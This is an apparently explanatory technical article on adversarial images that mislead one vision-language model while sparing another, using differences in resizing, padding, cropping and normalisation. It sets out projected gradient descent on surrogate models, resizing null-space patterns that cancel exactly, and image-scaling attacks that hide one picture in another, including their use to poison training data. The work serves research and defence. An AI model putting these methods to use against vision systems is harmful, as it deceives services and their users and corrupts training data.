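# Adversarial images that fool one vision model and spare another with different preprocessing

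## From image file to model input

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. Suppose someone changes the pixels in a photograph of a lighthouse too slightly for the eye to notice, then uploads the file to two assistants. One describes a bowl of lemons and the other describes a lighthouse. The results may differ entirely because the assistants run different neural networks. Each assistant also runs software that converts the file into numbers before its network receives it, and the two conversions may differ enough that the alteration reaches one network intact and the other damaged.

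The preprocessing pipeline is the fixed sequence of steps (decoding, resizing, padding, cropping, tiling, normalisation) that turns an image file into the numbers a model receives. The target system is the model and pipeline the attacker wants to mislead, here the assistant that answered with lemons. The spared system is the model and pipeline the attacker wants to leave unaffected. Selectivity is the degree to which an image misleads the target system while leaving the spared system's answer the same as for the clean image. Most systems of interest today are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text.

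In 2019 researchers published image-scaling attacks, in which an image shows different content once software shrinks it. In 2021 other researchers built images that misled a classifier behind one camera's processing but not one behind another's. In *Steal the Patch Size* (2026), Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues took this approach to commercial VLMs, with images designed to fool GPT-4o but not Claude 3.7, and others designed to do the reverse.

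### One photograph, three pipelines

Decoding a JPEG file undoes its compression and produces three whole numbers per pixel, the brightness of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. A colour photograph 1024 pixels wide and 768 high becomes an array of 1024 × 768 × 3 numbers, about 2.36 million. Systems can differ even at this step, because some cameras store photographs sideways with a note to rotate them, and not all software applies the note.

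The last step is normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers into the range used to train the network. For example, under the settings for an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, published on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the software divides each value by 255, subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.5, so that 0 becomes −1 and 255 becomes 1. Normalisation doesn't change the size of the array. That size is set by the steps between decoding and normalisation, which differ between models.

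A fixed-resolution pipeline resizes every image to one size. Google's open model Gemma 3 is an example, with an input of 896 × 896 pixels according to Google's *Vision understanding*. Resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted mix of nearby old ones, and the interpolation kernel is the set of weights. Since the photograph is not square, a pipeline of this kind has to do something about its shape:

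- Stretching shrinks the width to 87.5% and enlarges the height to about 117%.
- Padding adds blank pixels. With 256 blank rows the photograph becomes a 1024 × 1024 square, which the software then shrinks, so that the photograph itself fills 896 × 672 pixels of the result.
- Cropping throws pixels away. Losing 128 columns on each side leaves a 768 × 768 square, which the software then enlarges.

Each of these produces an array of 896 × 896 × 3, about 2.41 million numbers, so an observer can infer little from the size alone about where a given pixel of the photograph ended up, or at what scale.

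A dynamic-resolution pipeline lets the model's input size vary with the image. The model usually uses a vision transformer, which cuts its input into square patches and turns them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A vision transformer can accept many input sizes as long as the patches fit. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* gives sample code for its Qwen models that rounds each side of an image to the nearest multiple of 32. Both 1024 and 768 are already multiples of 32, so the photograph keeps its decoded size of 1024 × 768 × 3. The settings on Hugging Face give a patch size of 16 pixels per side, which makes 64 × 48 = 3,072 patches. The network merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, which leaves 768 tokens, and two more mark the start and end of the image.

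According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the pipeline for its Claude models pads the right and bottom edges of an image with blank pixels, bringing each side up to the next multiple of 28. The photograph gains 12 columns and 16 rows and becomes 1036 × 784 × 3. Its original pixels keep the same coordinates, measured from the top-left corner.

The remaining design cuts a large image into tiles of one size and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. GPT-4o works this way at its "high" detail setting. OpenAI says the software first shrinks an image to fit a 2048-pixel square, shrinks it again if the shorter side still exceeds 768 pixels, and then covers it with 512-pixel squares. The photograph needs no shrinking and takes four tiles. The lower two tiles each hold only 256 rows of the photograph, and OpenAI does not say what fills the rest.

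The evidence for the thumbnail is weaker. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Resize parameter for gpt-4-vision-preview*, describes a 512 × 512 thumbnail that the model receives before the tiles. Hu and colleagues also report that high detail adds crops to the basic input. The billing is consistent with this, since OpenAI bills 85 base tokens for any GPT-4o image and 170 more for each tile, but only the 85 at low detail. If the model does receive the thumbnail and the software fills out the lower tiles to full size, the photograph becomes five 512 × 512 × 3 arrays, about 3.93 million numbers in total, and every part of the scene appears at two scales.

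The same model can also receive an image through different preprocessing pipelines. GPT-6 Astra, a current OpenAI model, receives the photograph at 1024 × 768 by default and at 512 × 384 if the user selects low detail, a fourfold difference in area. Preprocessing can also vary with where the model runs. Alibaba Cloud's sample code shrinks a 200 × 200 icon to 192 × 192 pixels. Keras' *Qwen3_5ImageConverter*, part of an open-source library that can run Qwen3.5, would enlarge the same icon, as it does any image below 65,536 pixels (256 × 256). The hosted version of an open model may therefore not receive the same pixel array as a copy that a tester runs at home.

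### What vendors document in late 2026

An outsider can now compute the array size for OpenAI and Anthropic models from the published rules. Anthropic's *Vision* lists limits for two tiers of Claude models. Claude 4.7 and later accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 visual tokens, each covering 28 × 28 pixels. Older models accept up to 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1,568 visual tokens. Images that exceed either limit are shrunk until they meet both.

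Google publishes much less about Gemini. Google's *Media resolution* gives only the approximate number of tokens per image at each setting. Google Cloud's *Image understanding* says that Gemini 3 replaced an earlier method, Pan and Scan, with a variable-length token sequence. That suggests dynamic resolution, but it isn't enough to calculate the size in pixels. For qwen4-max, the newest Qwen model, Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* lists a maximum of 16 million pixels per image, but the sample code with the rounding rule covers earlier models.

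| Vendor and models | Documented handling | The 1024 × 768 photograph becomes | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 32-pixel squares; no enlarging. Low detail fits the image within 512 × 512; high allows 2,500 squares; the default keeps the original size, up to 30,000 squares | 512 × 384 at low detail, otherwise 1024 × 768 | Interpolation kernel; normalisation; any rule for GPT-6.2 Astra |
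| Anthropic: Claude 4.7 and later | Shrinks to 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens at most, then pads to multiples of 28 | 1036 × 784 | Interpolation kernel; normalisation |
| Google: Gemini 3 and 4 | About 280, 560, 1,120 (default) or 2,240 tokens per image | Unknown | Size in pixels; patch size; resizing rule; kernel; normalisation |
| Alibaba Cloud: Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.7 | Rounds sides to multiples of 32; one token per 32 × 32 pixels; adjustable pixel limit | 1024 × 768 | Kernel and normalisation of the hosted service |

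Most of these pipelines hardly need to change the photograph, but they differ more on a 1920 × 1080 screenshot. GPT-6 Astra receives it at full size by default. Claude 4.7 and later models receive it padded to 1932 × 1092, while older Claude models receive a copy shrunk to 1456 × 819 and padded to 1456 × 840. Alibaba Cloud's sample code, with its example pixel limit, stretches the height by eight pixels to 1088. GPT-4o's high-detail rule shrinks the screenshot to 1365 × 768 and covers it with six tiles. Whether two systems process a file the same way therefore depends partly on its dimensions.

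The squares that vendors document may differ in size from the model's patches. The open Qwen model merges each two-by-two group of 16-pixel patches into one token, which covers a 32-pixel square. Without access to the models' internals, Hu and colleagues inferred a patch size of 14 pixels for Claude 3.7 and 16 for GPT-4.1-mini, each half the side of the vendor's documented square. The same merging would explain this, though neither vendor's guide mentions it.

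Hu and colleagues treat such settings as private information that an attacker has to recover by probing, but more of them are now public. Anthropic's 2025 documentation gave only a limit of "~1,600 tokens", while its current guide includes code for the exact dimensions. The kernel and the normalisation constants remain hidden for the closed models. The kernel matters because two pipelines can produce arrays of identical size from different mixtures of the same pixels. Both are public for the open Qwen model, whose settings file specifies resampling method 3, the code for bicubic interpolation in the Python imaging library Pillow.

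### How an attacker computes an adversarial image

The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. Researchers usually cap it with a limit on each number in the array. Hu and colleagues use 8/255, a common choice, which means that no red, green or blue value may move by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. In symbols, with δ for the perturbation and ε for the limit, the condition is

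$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = 8/255.$$

The norm on the left is the largest change to any single value. It does not limit how many values change, so an attacker may change all 2.36 million, and usually changes most of them. The limit applies to the image in the file, but the network receives the perturbation after preprocessing.

To choose the changes, attackers use gradient-based optimisation:

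1. The attacker picks a wrong answer for the model to give, such as "a bowl of lemons", and starts from a perturbation of zero or of faint random noise.
2. The attacker runs the altered image through the pipeline and the network and computes the loss, a number that falls as the output approaches the chosen answer.
3. Working backwards through the same calculation yields the gradient. For every value in the image, it gives the direction and the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly.
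4. The attacker moves each value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit or leaves the range from 0 to 255.
5. The attacker repeats the last three steps until the loss stops falling.

With x for the clean image, π for the pipeline, F for the network, ℓ for the loss and η for the size of a step, one round is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(F(\pi(x+\delta)))\big).$$

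This is projected gradient descent (PGD); "projected" refers to the cutting back. Each change is tiny, but the attacker chooses millions of them to push the output in the same direction, and together they can change it a lot. Because the formula includes the pipeline π, the attacker fits the perturbation to that pipeline, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will work with another.

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. An attacker who can only send images and read the answers, as with a commercial assistant, has black-box access and normally computes the adversarial image on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target. Attackers often use several surrogates at once, hoping that an image that misleads all of them will also mislead an unknown model. An adversarial image transfers when it fools a model that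 was not used to compute it.

Adversarial images transfer to commercial VLMs well enough to be a practical concern. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues ran plain PGD against a set of public CLIP models. CLIP models map images and captions into one numerical space, so the loss can measure how far the altered photograph lies from the attacker's chosen content. The resulting images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, even though the attackers knew nothing about those models' weights or architectures. The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the attacker's chosen outcome occurs under a stated criterion. It ranged from 22% to 100% on six models, across hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or to get images past content filters.

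Zhang and colleagues note from earlier work that images designed to make a model break its rules or follow hidden instructions transfer unreliably between models. Images that make a model misidentify objects transfer more consistently, which they attribute to low-level visual representations that different networks share. These shared representations make it harder to fool only one system, because a perturbation that works on the target can also work on the system meant to be spared. The attacker therefore needs some difference between the two systems to exploit.

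### Why the other system may be unaffected

When an altered image misleads one assistant but not another, the attack has often just failed to transfer. The attacker may have wanted to mislead both systems, or may never have considered the second. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, an ordinary attack with no provision for sparing any model misled GPT-4o far more often than Claude 3.7. An attacker could also make a hundred ordinary adversarial images, test them on two services and publish the one that misleads only one service. That image would look designed to spare the other service, though no step of the computation was designed to make it selective.

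An attacker can also build an image to fool one network, $F_A$, and spare another, $F_B$. The attacker changes the image to push $F_A$ towards the wrong answer while keeping $F_B$ at the answer it gave on the clean image. This attack relies on differences between the networks' weights, so it can work even when their preprocessing is identical and both receive the same array.

An attacker who exploits a difference in preprocessing instead keeps the network $F$ fixed in the computation and varies the pipeline, seeking a perturbation that misleads $F$ behind pipeline $\pi_A$ but has little effect on $F$ behind pipeline $\pi_B$. Hu and colleagues do this with the same three surrogates behind both pipelines. They acknowledge that there is no difference to exploit when two systems preprocess images identically, for example when both resize everything to 336 × 336. An image built against one system's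 network could still fool that system and spare the other.

With open models, a tester can separate these cases by swapping the networks and preprocessing pipelines. If one network gives the wrong answer with one pipeline and the right answer with the other, the difference comes from the preprocessing. If two networks give different answers for an identical array, the difference comes from the networks. Neither test shows whether the attacker intended the difference, since a perturbation can also fail by accident with a second pipeline. An outside tester cannot swap the parts of two commercial assistants because each network comes with its own pipeline. The two answers alone do not show whether the networks or the preprocessing made the difference.

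## What resizing, padding, cropping and normalisation do to a perturbation

If two systems run the same network with different preprocessing, an altered image can fool one but not the other only if some preprocessing step removes, weakens or distorts the perturbation. Cropping deletes whatever lies outside the crop, and shrinking cancels many patterns completely. Padding and normalisation delete nothing, but both can disrupt an attack computed for other settings.

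### Cropping and padding

One pipeline described earlier crops 128 columns from each side of the 1024 × 768 lighthouse photograph. If an attacker changes only those 256 columns, a quarter of the picture, the changes reach a system that pads the photograph, but the cropping system receives the same array as it would from the clean photograph. An attacker can't hide changes from the padding system in the same way, because every pixel inside the crop also reaches that system.

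The attacker then has to mislead the target by changing only the margins, but a small area can be enough. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Qin used the attacked network's weights to optimise a single 16 × 16 square, about 0.5% of the image, with no limit on its pixel values. The square changed the answer of DeiT-small, a vision transformer, on 61.5% of images, and that of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 30.6%. Such squares are conspicuous. When the changes were too small to notice, the rates were 11.2% and 2.9% on smaller versions of the two networks.

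An attacker who doesn't know about a crop wastes effort changing border pixels that the crop removes. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured this in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* for attackers who see only a system's final label and search by sending it many altered images. The system cropped 256 × 256 images to their central 224 × 224 pixels. Attacks that ignored the crop ended with perturbations 8–16% larger than attacks that left the border alone, close to the 14% expected from the border's size.

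Mild cropping and rescaling have much less effect on a perturbation that an attacker computes on a surrogate model and sends once. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 and tested them on other classifiers, using only photographs that all the classifiers had got right. The attack misled the classifiers 13.84% of the time without their usual preprocessing and 12.21% of the time with each one's own resizing and cropping restored, a loss of about one success in eight. An accidental mismatch of this size does little to help an attacker fool one model and spare another.

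Padding keeps every pixel but can move the picture. Anthropic's padding leaves the picture where it was, but a pipeline that centres it shifts it. With a patch size of 16, adding eight blank rows at the top makes each patch below the top row hold the lower half of one old patch and the upper half of the next. A pipeline that pads the picture to a square and then shrinks the square also changes the picture's scale.

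A small shift can remove most of a perturbation's effect. When Gu and colleagues moved their optimised squares by one pixel, the squares fooled DeiT-small on only about 0.3% of images. When they moved the squares by 16 pixels, so that each again covered exactly one patch, the rate was about 8%. The squares lost nearly all their effect on ResNet-50 after either shift, even though it has no patch grid. Misalignment with the grid therefore can't explain the whole loss, but the attack partly recovered at 16 pixels only on the transformers.

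An attacker who plans for the misalignment does much better. When Gu and colleagues optimised squares at random positions that straddled several patches, the rate on DeiT-small was 47.9%, against 61.5% for aligned squares. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) reports a similar comparison on a DeiT-S trained without a defence. Aligned squares raised the network's loss much more than squares centred on the corner where four patches meet, but both reduced its accuracy under attack to zero. So a shifted grid may protect a system from an attack computed for another alignment, but it gives no general protection.

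### Normalisation, rounding and clipping

Normalisation turns each value x into (x − m)/s, where m is a mean and s a standard deviation. Anyone who knows the two constants can undo it. A perturbation δ becomes δ/s, which is zero only if δ is zero, so normalisation can't remove a perturbation from the network's input.

Wrong constants can still mislead the attacker's gradient computation. The open Qwen model described earlier uses 0.5 for both the mean and the standard deviation, so a white pixel becomes 1. Many classifiers instead use constants derived from the ImageNet photograph collection. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) lists them as 0.485 and 0.229 for red, which turns a white pixel's red value into about 2.25. An attacker who assumed the ImageNet constants for the Qwen model would compute gradients for a picture with more than twice the contrast that the network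 receives. The factor 1/s doesn't matter by itself, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, but the attacker would be taking the gradient at the wrong point, where a different change may look best.

Much resizing software rounds its results to whole brightness levels, which can erase or enlarge a faint perturbation, depending on both the perturbation and the photograph. Suppose a pipeline averages 2 × 2 blocks and an attacker raises one pixel of a block by one level, so the average rises by a quarter of a level. An average of 120 becomes 120.25 and rounds back to 120, so the change disappears. An average of 120.25, which would have rounded to 120, becomes 120.5 and may round up to 121, so the change grows to a full level.

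Clipping has a similar effect at the ends of the pixel range. Resizing methods with negative weights can produce values below 0 or above 255, which the software sets to 0 or 255.

### Resizing as a linear map

The weights in an interpolation kernel don't depend on the picture. Before rounding, resizing is therefore a linear map, which we can write as a matrix R. For a clean image x and a perturbation δ,

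$$R(x+\delta) = Rx + R\delta .$$

The system receives the resized photograph plus the resized perturbation. If Rδ is zero, it receives the clean input. The null space of R is the set of all perturbations for which this happens. For a target system A and a spared system B, exact selectivity through resizing requires

$$R_B\,\delta = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad R_A\,\delta \neq 0 .$$

The first condition guarantees that B gives the same answer as on the clean image, apart from any randomness in the model. The second guarantees only that some change reaches A's network, so the attacker still has to shape that change to mislead the network.

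Shrinking a 1024 × 1024 image to 512 × 512 reduces each channel from 1,048,576 values to 262,144. The null space therefore contains at least 786,432 independent directions per channel, three quarters of the total, in which an attacker can change the file without changing the resized image. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all directions, so shrinking the image removes at least three quarters of that energy on average.

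If A also shrinks the image to 512 × 512, it loses at least 524,288 of the directions that B loses. That leaves up to 262,144 directions that change A's input but not B's, as many as there are values in A's input. In the best case for the attacker, and with no limit on pixel values, the attacker could use them to turn A's input into any picture without changing B's.

The matrix also gives a way to remove the part of a perturbation that B would receive. Sitawarin and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse R⁺, which gives the smallest change in the file that produces a desired change after resizing. The same tool splits a perturbation in two, and subtracting one part,

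$$\delta' = \delta - R_B^{+}R_B\,\delta ,$$

leaves a perturbation in B's null space. The values of δ′ are usually fractions, however, and an image file needs whole numbers.

### Two patterns that vanish under one method and survive another

Libraries such as Pillow resize an image along one axis and then along the other. If the first pass removes a pattern from every row, none of it remains for the second pass, so a single row is enough for an example.

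Suppose system B halves the width with Pillow's bicubic method. Each new pixel replaces a pair of old ones but draws on eight, with the weights

$$\tfrac{1}{256}\,(-3,\,-9,\,29,\,111,\,111,\,29,\,-9,\,-3).$$

The two weights of 111 belong to the pair itself. Now add the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) to four neighbouring pixels, starting on the second pixel of a pair. Five new pixels draw on at least part of the pattern:

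| Weights that meet the pattern (times 256) | Contribution to the new pixel (times 256) |
|---|---|
| −9, −3 meet 1, −3 | −9 + 9 = 0 |
| 111, 29, −9, −3 meet the whole pattern | 111 − 87 − 27 + 3 = 0 |
| 29, 111, 111, 29 meet the whole pattern | 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0 |
| −3, −9, 29, 111 meet the whole pattern | −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 |
| −3, −9 meet 3, −1 | −9 + 9 = 0 |

None of the perturbation reaches B. Suppose system A instead halves the width by averaging each pair of pixels. The pattern spans three pairs, whose averages change by 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so a trace of it reaches A. Nearest-neighbour sampling, which keeps one pixel of each pair, would change the three output pixels by either (0, −3, −1) or (1, 3, 0), depending on which pixel it keeps.

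The pattern (1, −1) on the two pixels of one pair has the opposite effect. Averaging the pair gives zero, but bicubic halving returns about −0.01, 0.15, 0, −0.15 and 0.01 at five neighbouring pixels. An attacker can therefore choose which system to spare, even though both shrink the image to the same size.

If (1, −3, 3, −1) begins on the first pixel of a pair, bicubic halving no longer cancels it, and some pixels in the smaller image change by almost 0.5. Adding one blank column on the left before shrinking the image would cause this shift.

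Exact cancellation also weakens the attack. Under the usual limit of eight levels, an attacker can double the first pattern so that its largest change is six levels, but the averaging system then receives a change of only one level. The second pattern can use all eight levels, of which the bicubic system receives about 1.2. Repeating the patterns with suitable signs can double the changes these systems receive. A broad, smooth change of eight levels would reach both systems at nearly full strength, so it would not spare either one.

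### Where this kind of selectivity is impossible

If A and B preprocess images identically, any perturbation that vanishes for B also vanishes for A. The same is true if A further processes the image B receives. For example, sharpening or cropping B's 512 × 512 image can't recover a perturbation that is already gone.

Even different kernels can have the same null space. Bilinear halving with a suitably wide kernel has the weights (1, 3, 3, 1)/8. Sharpening its output with the weights (−3, 38, −3)/32 gives exactly the bicubic weights above, before rounding and away from the edges of the image. Bicubic halving is therefore bilinear halving followed by a mild, reversible sharpening, so both methods cancel exactly the same perturbations. At this ratio, an attacker can't use exact cancellation to spare a model that uses one method and mislead a model that uses the other, even though the two methods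 produce visibly different pictures.

Shrinking in stages usually doesn't create such a relation because, as Shocher explains, halving an image twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter of its width in one step. For example, the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) vanishes when software halves the image with bicubic resizing, but a direct bicubic reduction to a quarter leaves changes of up to about 0.03. Averaging over aligned blocks is an exception, because the average of the averages equals the average of the whole block.

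A pipeline that keeps an image at native resolution has no null space. With GPT-6 Astra at its default setting, for example, every change to the 1024 × 768 photograph reaches the network. Enlarging an image generally discards nothing either. An attacker can still try to spare such a system, but has to rely on how its network responds to the perturbation. If the attacker instead targets the native-resolution system and wants to spare one that shrinks the image, they can again choose a perturbation that the shrinking cancels exactly.

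An adversarial pattern can fool a system that cuts an image into tiles and adds a thumbnail if it survives in either the tiles or the thumbnail. This makes such systems easier to fool but harder to spare, since sparing them requires the pattern to vanish from both.

### Exact cancellation in released models

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, searched for such patterns in the preprocessing software of released VLMs, to use them for measurement. When a VLM misjudges an image, you can't tell from the answer alone whether the network overlooked a detail or never received it. Their tool, AliasForge, ensures that the detail never reaches the network. It makes two images with different correct answers, for example one with two marks and one with three, that preprocessing turns into identical arrays. They call these images a certified pair.

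AliasForge works in four steps:

1. It reconstructs the resizing step as a matrix of whole numbers, which is possible because the software stores its weights in that form, and checks that the matrix reproduces the library's output bit for bit.
2. It searches for a pattern of whole numbers that the matrix turns into zero and whose largest entry is at most 255, the full range of a pixel.
3. It adds multiples of the pattern to selected rows, drawing a visible mark in one image that the other lacks.
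4. It runs both images through the complete preprocessing software and compares everything the software passes to the model.

The method works only for some kernels and scaling ratios because the patterns must consist of whole numbers. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that every downscaler of this type has whole-number patterns that vanish, but even the smallest may have entries too large for an image file. For bicubic halving, the smallest is (1, −3, 3, −1). For halving with Lanczos, another common kernel, any such pattern away from the edges must have an entry of at least 63,150. At a ratio of 1.5, the minimum exceeds five billion for bicubic, bilinear and Lanczos.

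The researchers checked 20 bicubic configurations, each a released model's resizing step at a stated input and output size. AliasForge could construct pairs for 17, all with whole-number ratios. It ruled out the other three, which had ratios of 1.5 or 2.5. They then built pairs for three models:

| Model | Resizing | Certified pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Halving | 15 of 15 attempts |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Halving | 10 of 10 attempts |
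| VisualPRM-8B | Nine tiles at half size and a thumbnail at one sixth | 20 of 20 attempts |
| Controls | Several designs | 0 of 147 attempts |

The controls included patterns of the same size and position that lay outside the null space, and images that the software didn't shrink. The researchers also compared the models' raw scores for 18 of the pairs, and the two images in each pair received identical scores. All 24 attempts on the preprocessing software of four other models also succeeded.

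A certified pair meets the condition R_B δ = 0 beyond doubt. The researchers had no reason to look for a second system that the same difference would mislead, so the study shows that the difference spares one system without testing whether it misleads another. The marks in the main experiments changed pixels by up to 60 levels, and by up to 140 for the model with tiles, far above the usual limit of eight.

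Ordinary photographs also rarely meet the conditions. Of 200 benchmark images, none had a native size that gave a whole-number ratio. After the researchers resized them to 896 × 896 so that the model would halve them, 48 yielded a certified pair, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight. An attacker has more freedom because they choose the file's dimensions. But if a website recompresses the upload as a JPEG, the pixel values change and the guarantee no longer holds.

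In another respect, the study requires a closer match than an attacker needs. All 72 control patterns made by rounding fractional solutions to whole numbers failed because about 1% of the resized values still differed. A difference that small may not change a network's answer. A perfect match of the kind AliasForge builds is therefore ruled out for the three excluded configurations, but an attacker might still spare those systems in practice.

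### Aliasing

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to stripes one pixel wide. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, so an image at half size can hold only waves whose cycles spanned at least four of the original pixels. Good resizing software blurs the image first to remove finer waves, which is called antialiasing. If it blurs too little, the finer waves turn into coarse patterns that the original didn't contain, which is called aliasing.

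Suppose an attacker brightens the first column of every pair by eight levels and darkens the second by eight. Averaging each pair cancels the change, but nearest-neighbour sampling keeps only one column from each pair, so the whole resized photograph is eight levels brighter or darker.

The photograph gets brighter or darker depending on which column the software keeps, which varies between libraries. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) describes a synthetic image that turns completely black when resized with the nearest-neighbour method in Pillow, and completely white with the same method in OpenCV, another widely used library. The paper attributes the difference to how the two libraries round.

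*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues) traces the problem to the width of the kernel compared with the distance between samples. A bilinear kernel that isn't widened for shrinking uses at most two pixels in each direction. When software with that kernel shrinks an image eightfold, it uses at most two of every eight columns and two of every eight rows, or one pixel in sixteen. Changes to the other fifteen don't affect the result, but they would if the software averaged whole blocks. Changes to the pixels it uses reach the model at full strength, whereas block averaging would dilute them heavily, and image-scaling attacks exploit this dilution.

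### One kernel name, different results

A kernel's name doesn't settle whether the software widens it when it shrinks an image. Fixed-width bilinear halving simply averages pairs. The widened version has the weights (1, 3, 3, 1)/8. The two patterns from the worked example therefore separate two systems that both use "bilinear" resizing:

| Halving method | Largest change from (1, −3, 3, −1), starting on the second pixel of a pair | Largest change from (1, −1) within a pair |
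|---|---|---|
| Bicubic, widened | 0 | 0.15 |
| Bilinear, widened | 0 | 0.13 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 3 | 1 |

Cakiroglu and colleagues confirmed in real software that the first pattern vanishes bit for bit under widened bicubic and bilinear resizing, and that the second vanishes under fixed-width bilinear resizing. The first result held in both Pillow and torchvision, PyTorch's image library, with either whole-number or floating-point arithmetic.

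Libraries have long differed in whether they widen the resizing kernel when shrinking an image. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank a picture of a circle eightfold with several libraries. Pillow widened its kernels and produced a smooth circle, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch, at their default settings, used fixed-width kernels and produced severe aliasing.

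PyTorch's *Resize*, the documentation for torchvision's resizing function, states that antialiasing became the default in version 0.17. Before that, the function antialiased Pillow images by default but not PyTorch arrays. An earlier version of the documentation warned that this difference could significantly affect a network's performance. Two systems that use the same resizing call could therefore receive different arrays if they run different versions, or if one converts the image to a PyTorch array before resizing and the other afterwards.

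Libraries still handle antialiasing differently. In Shocher's 2026 comparison, Pillow, PyTorch with antialiasing, and JAX widened their kernels, while scikit-image first blurred the image with a separate filter. OpenCV kept its bicubic and Lanczos kernels at a fixed width, though it also offers area averaging. To reproduce a pipeline, a tester needs to know the library, its version and the antialiasing setting as well as the kernel's name.

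Resizing differences can change a network's answer even when nobody has altered the image. Shocher shrank 50 photographs from 2047 to 255 pixels per side, both directly and in five steps, and classified crops of the results with ResNet-18. Using five steps instead of one changed the answer for 2% of the crops with Pillow's Lanczos method and for 34% with scikit-image's cubic method. Random noise of the same magnitude often changed as many answers or more, so the classifier had no special weakness to resizing. A tester comparing two systems on an altered image therefore also needs their answers on the clean image, where they may already disagree.

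## Images whose content changes when they are downscaled

An image-scaling attack hides one picture inside another. A person who opens the file at full size sees a sheep, but a network given a shrunken copy gets a wolf. The attacker changes a small number of pixels as much as necessary, ignoring the usual limit of eight brightness levels, and relies on the resizing step to discard the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) describes the simplest case, in which nearest-neighbour sampling reduces a 4 × 4 image to 2 × 2. Four pixels determine the result, and the attacker can fill the other twelve with anything. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) automated the attack.

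### Hiding one picture in another

The procedure starts from a large cover picture S, which people should see, and a small hidden picture T, which the network should receive. It looks for the smallest change Δ to the cover that makes the shrunken file match the hidden picture:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty \le 255\,\varepsilon,\qquad 0 \le S+\Delta \le 255 .$$

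The attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 0.01, so no value in the downscaled image may differ from the hidden image by more than 2.55 levels. Unlike PGD, this attack doesn't involve a network in its formula, so the attacker needs no gradient from one.

Solving for all the pixels at once would be slow, since an 896 × 896 cover has 802,816 unknowns per colour channel. But because the software resizes one axis at a time, the whole step amounts to multiplying the image by two fixed matrices, one for the width and one for the height. Xiao and colleagues undo the two steps in reverse order:

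1. They shrink only the width of the cover, then alter this narrow picture so that shrinking its height produces the hidden picture. Each column is a separate small problem.
2. They alter the full-size cover so that shrinking its width produces the narrow picture from the first step. Here each row is a separate problem.

For a hidden picture of 224 × 224 pixels, this replaces the large problem with 224 column problems and 896 row problems, each with 896 unknowns. An attacker who has the resizing library can measure both matrices by resizing a black image with a white diagonal and reading the weights from the result.

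Xiao and colleagues first hid a 224 × 224 image of a wolf in a 672 × 224 image of a sheep. The attack worked with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing in the libraries behind three popular deep-learning frameworks. They then tested the image-recognition services of four cloud companies. They used probe images to infer each service's input size and resizing kernel, and hid the same sheep image in 935 photographs of other things. The services of Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent all gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top answer for every photograph. Microsoft's Azure service tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

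Attackers could also use these images to corrupt training data. A person who checks the labels sees sheep labelled as sheep, but the network trains on downscaled copies that show wolves.

### How few pixels decide the result

Quiring and colleagues, who trace the weakness to kernels too narrow for the distance between samples, express it as an inequality. If the kernel spans σ source pixels along each axis and the software shrinks each axis by a factor of β, the share r of source pixels that can affect the result satisfies

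$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

Nearest-neighbour sampling has a kernel one pixel wide. When it shrinks an 896 × 896 image to 224 × 224, a ratio of 4, it uses one pixel in sixteen, so 50,176 pixels determine the result and the other 752,640 have no effect. A fixed-width bilinear kernel uses at most a quarter of the pixels at this ratio. A fixed-width bicubic kernel is four pixels wide, so it skips pixels only at higher ratios, though it gives the outermost pixels in its span little weight. An attacker can raise the ratio by uploading a larger image, and at a high enough ratio any fixed-width kernel skips most of the pixels.

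Sparse changes are also easier to hide. Suppose the hidden picture is 128 levels brighter than the cover at every pixel the software uses. At a downscaling ratio of 4, the full-size image becomes only 8 levels brighter on average, and a viewer sees at most a fine grid of dots. If the software averaged 4 × 4 blocks instead, the attacker would have to raise the average of every block by 128 levels. A viewer would then see the hidden picture too, because the eye also blends fine detail.

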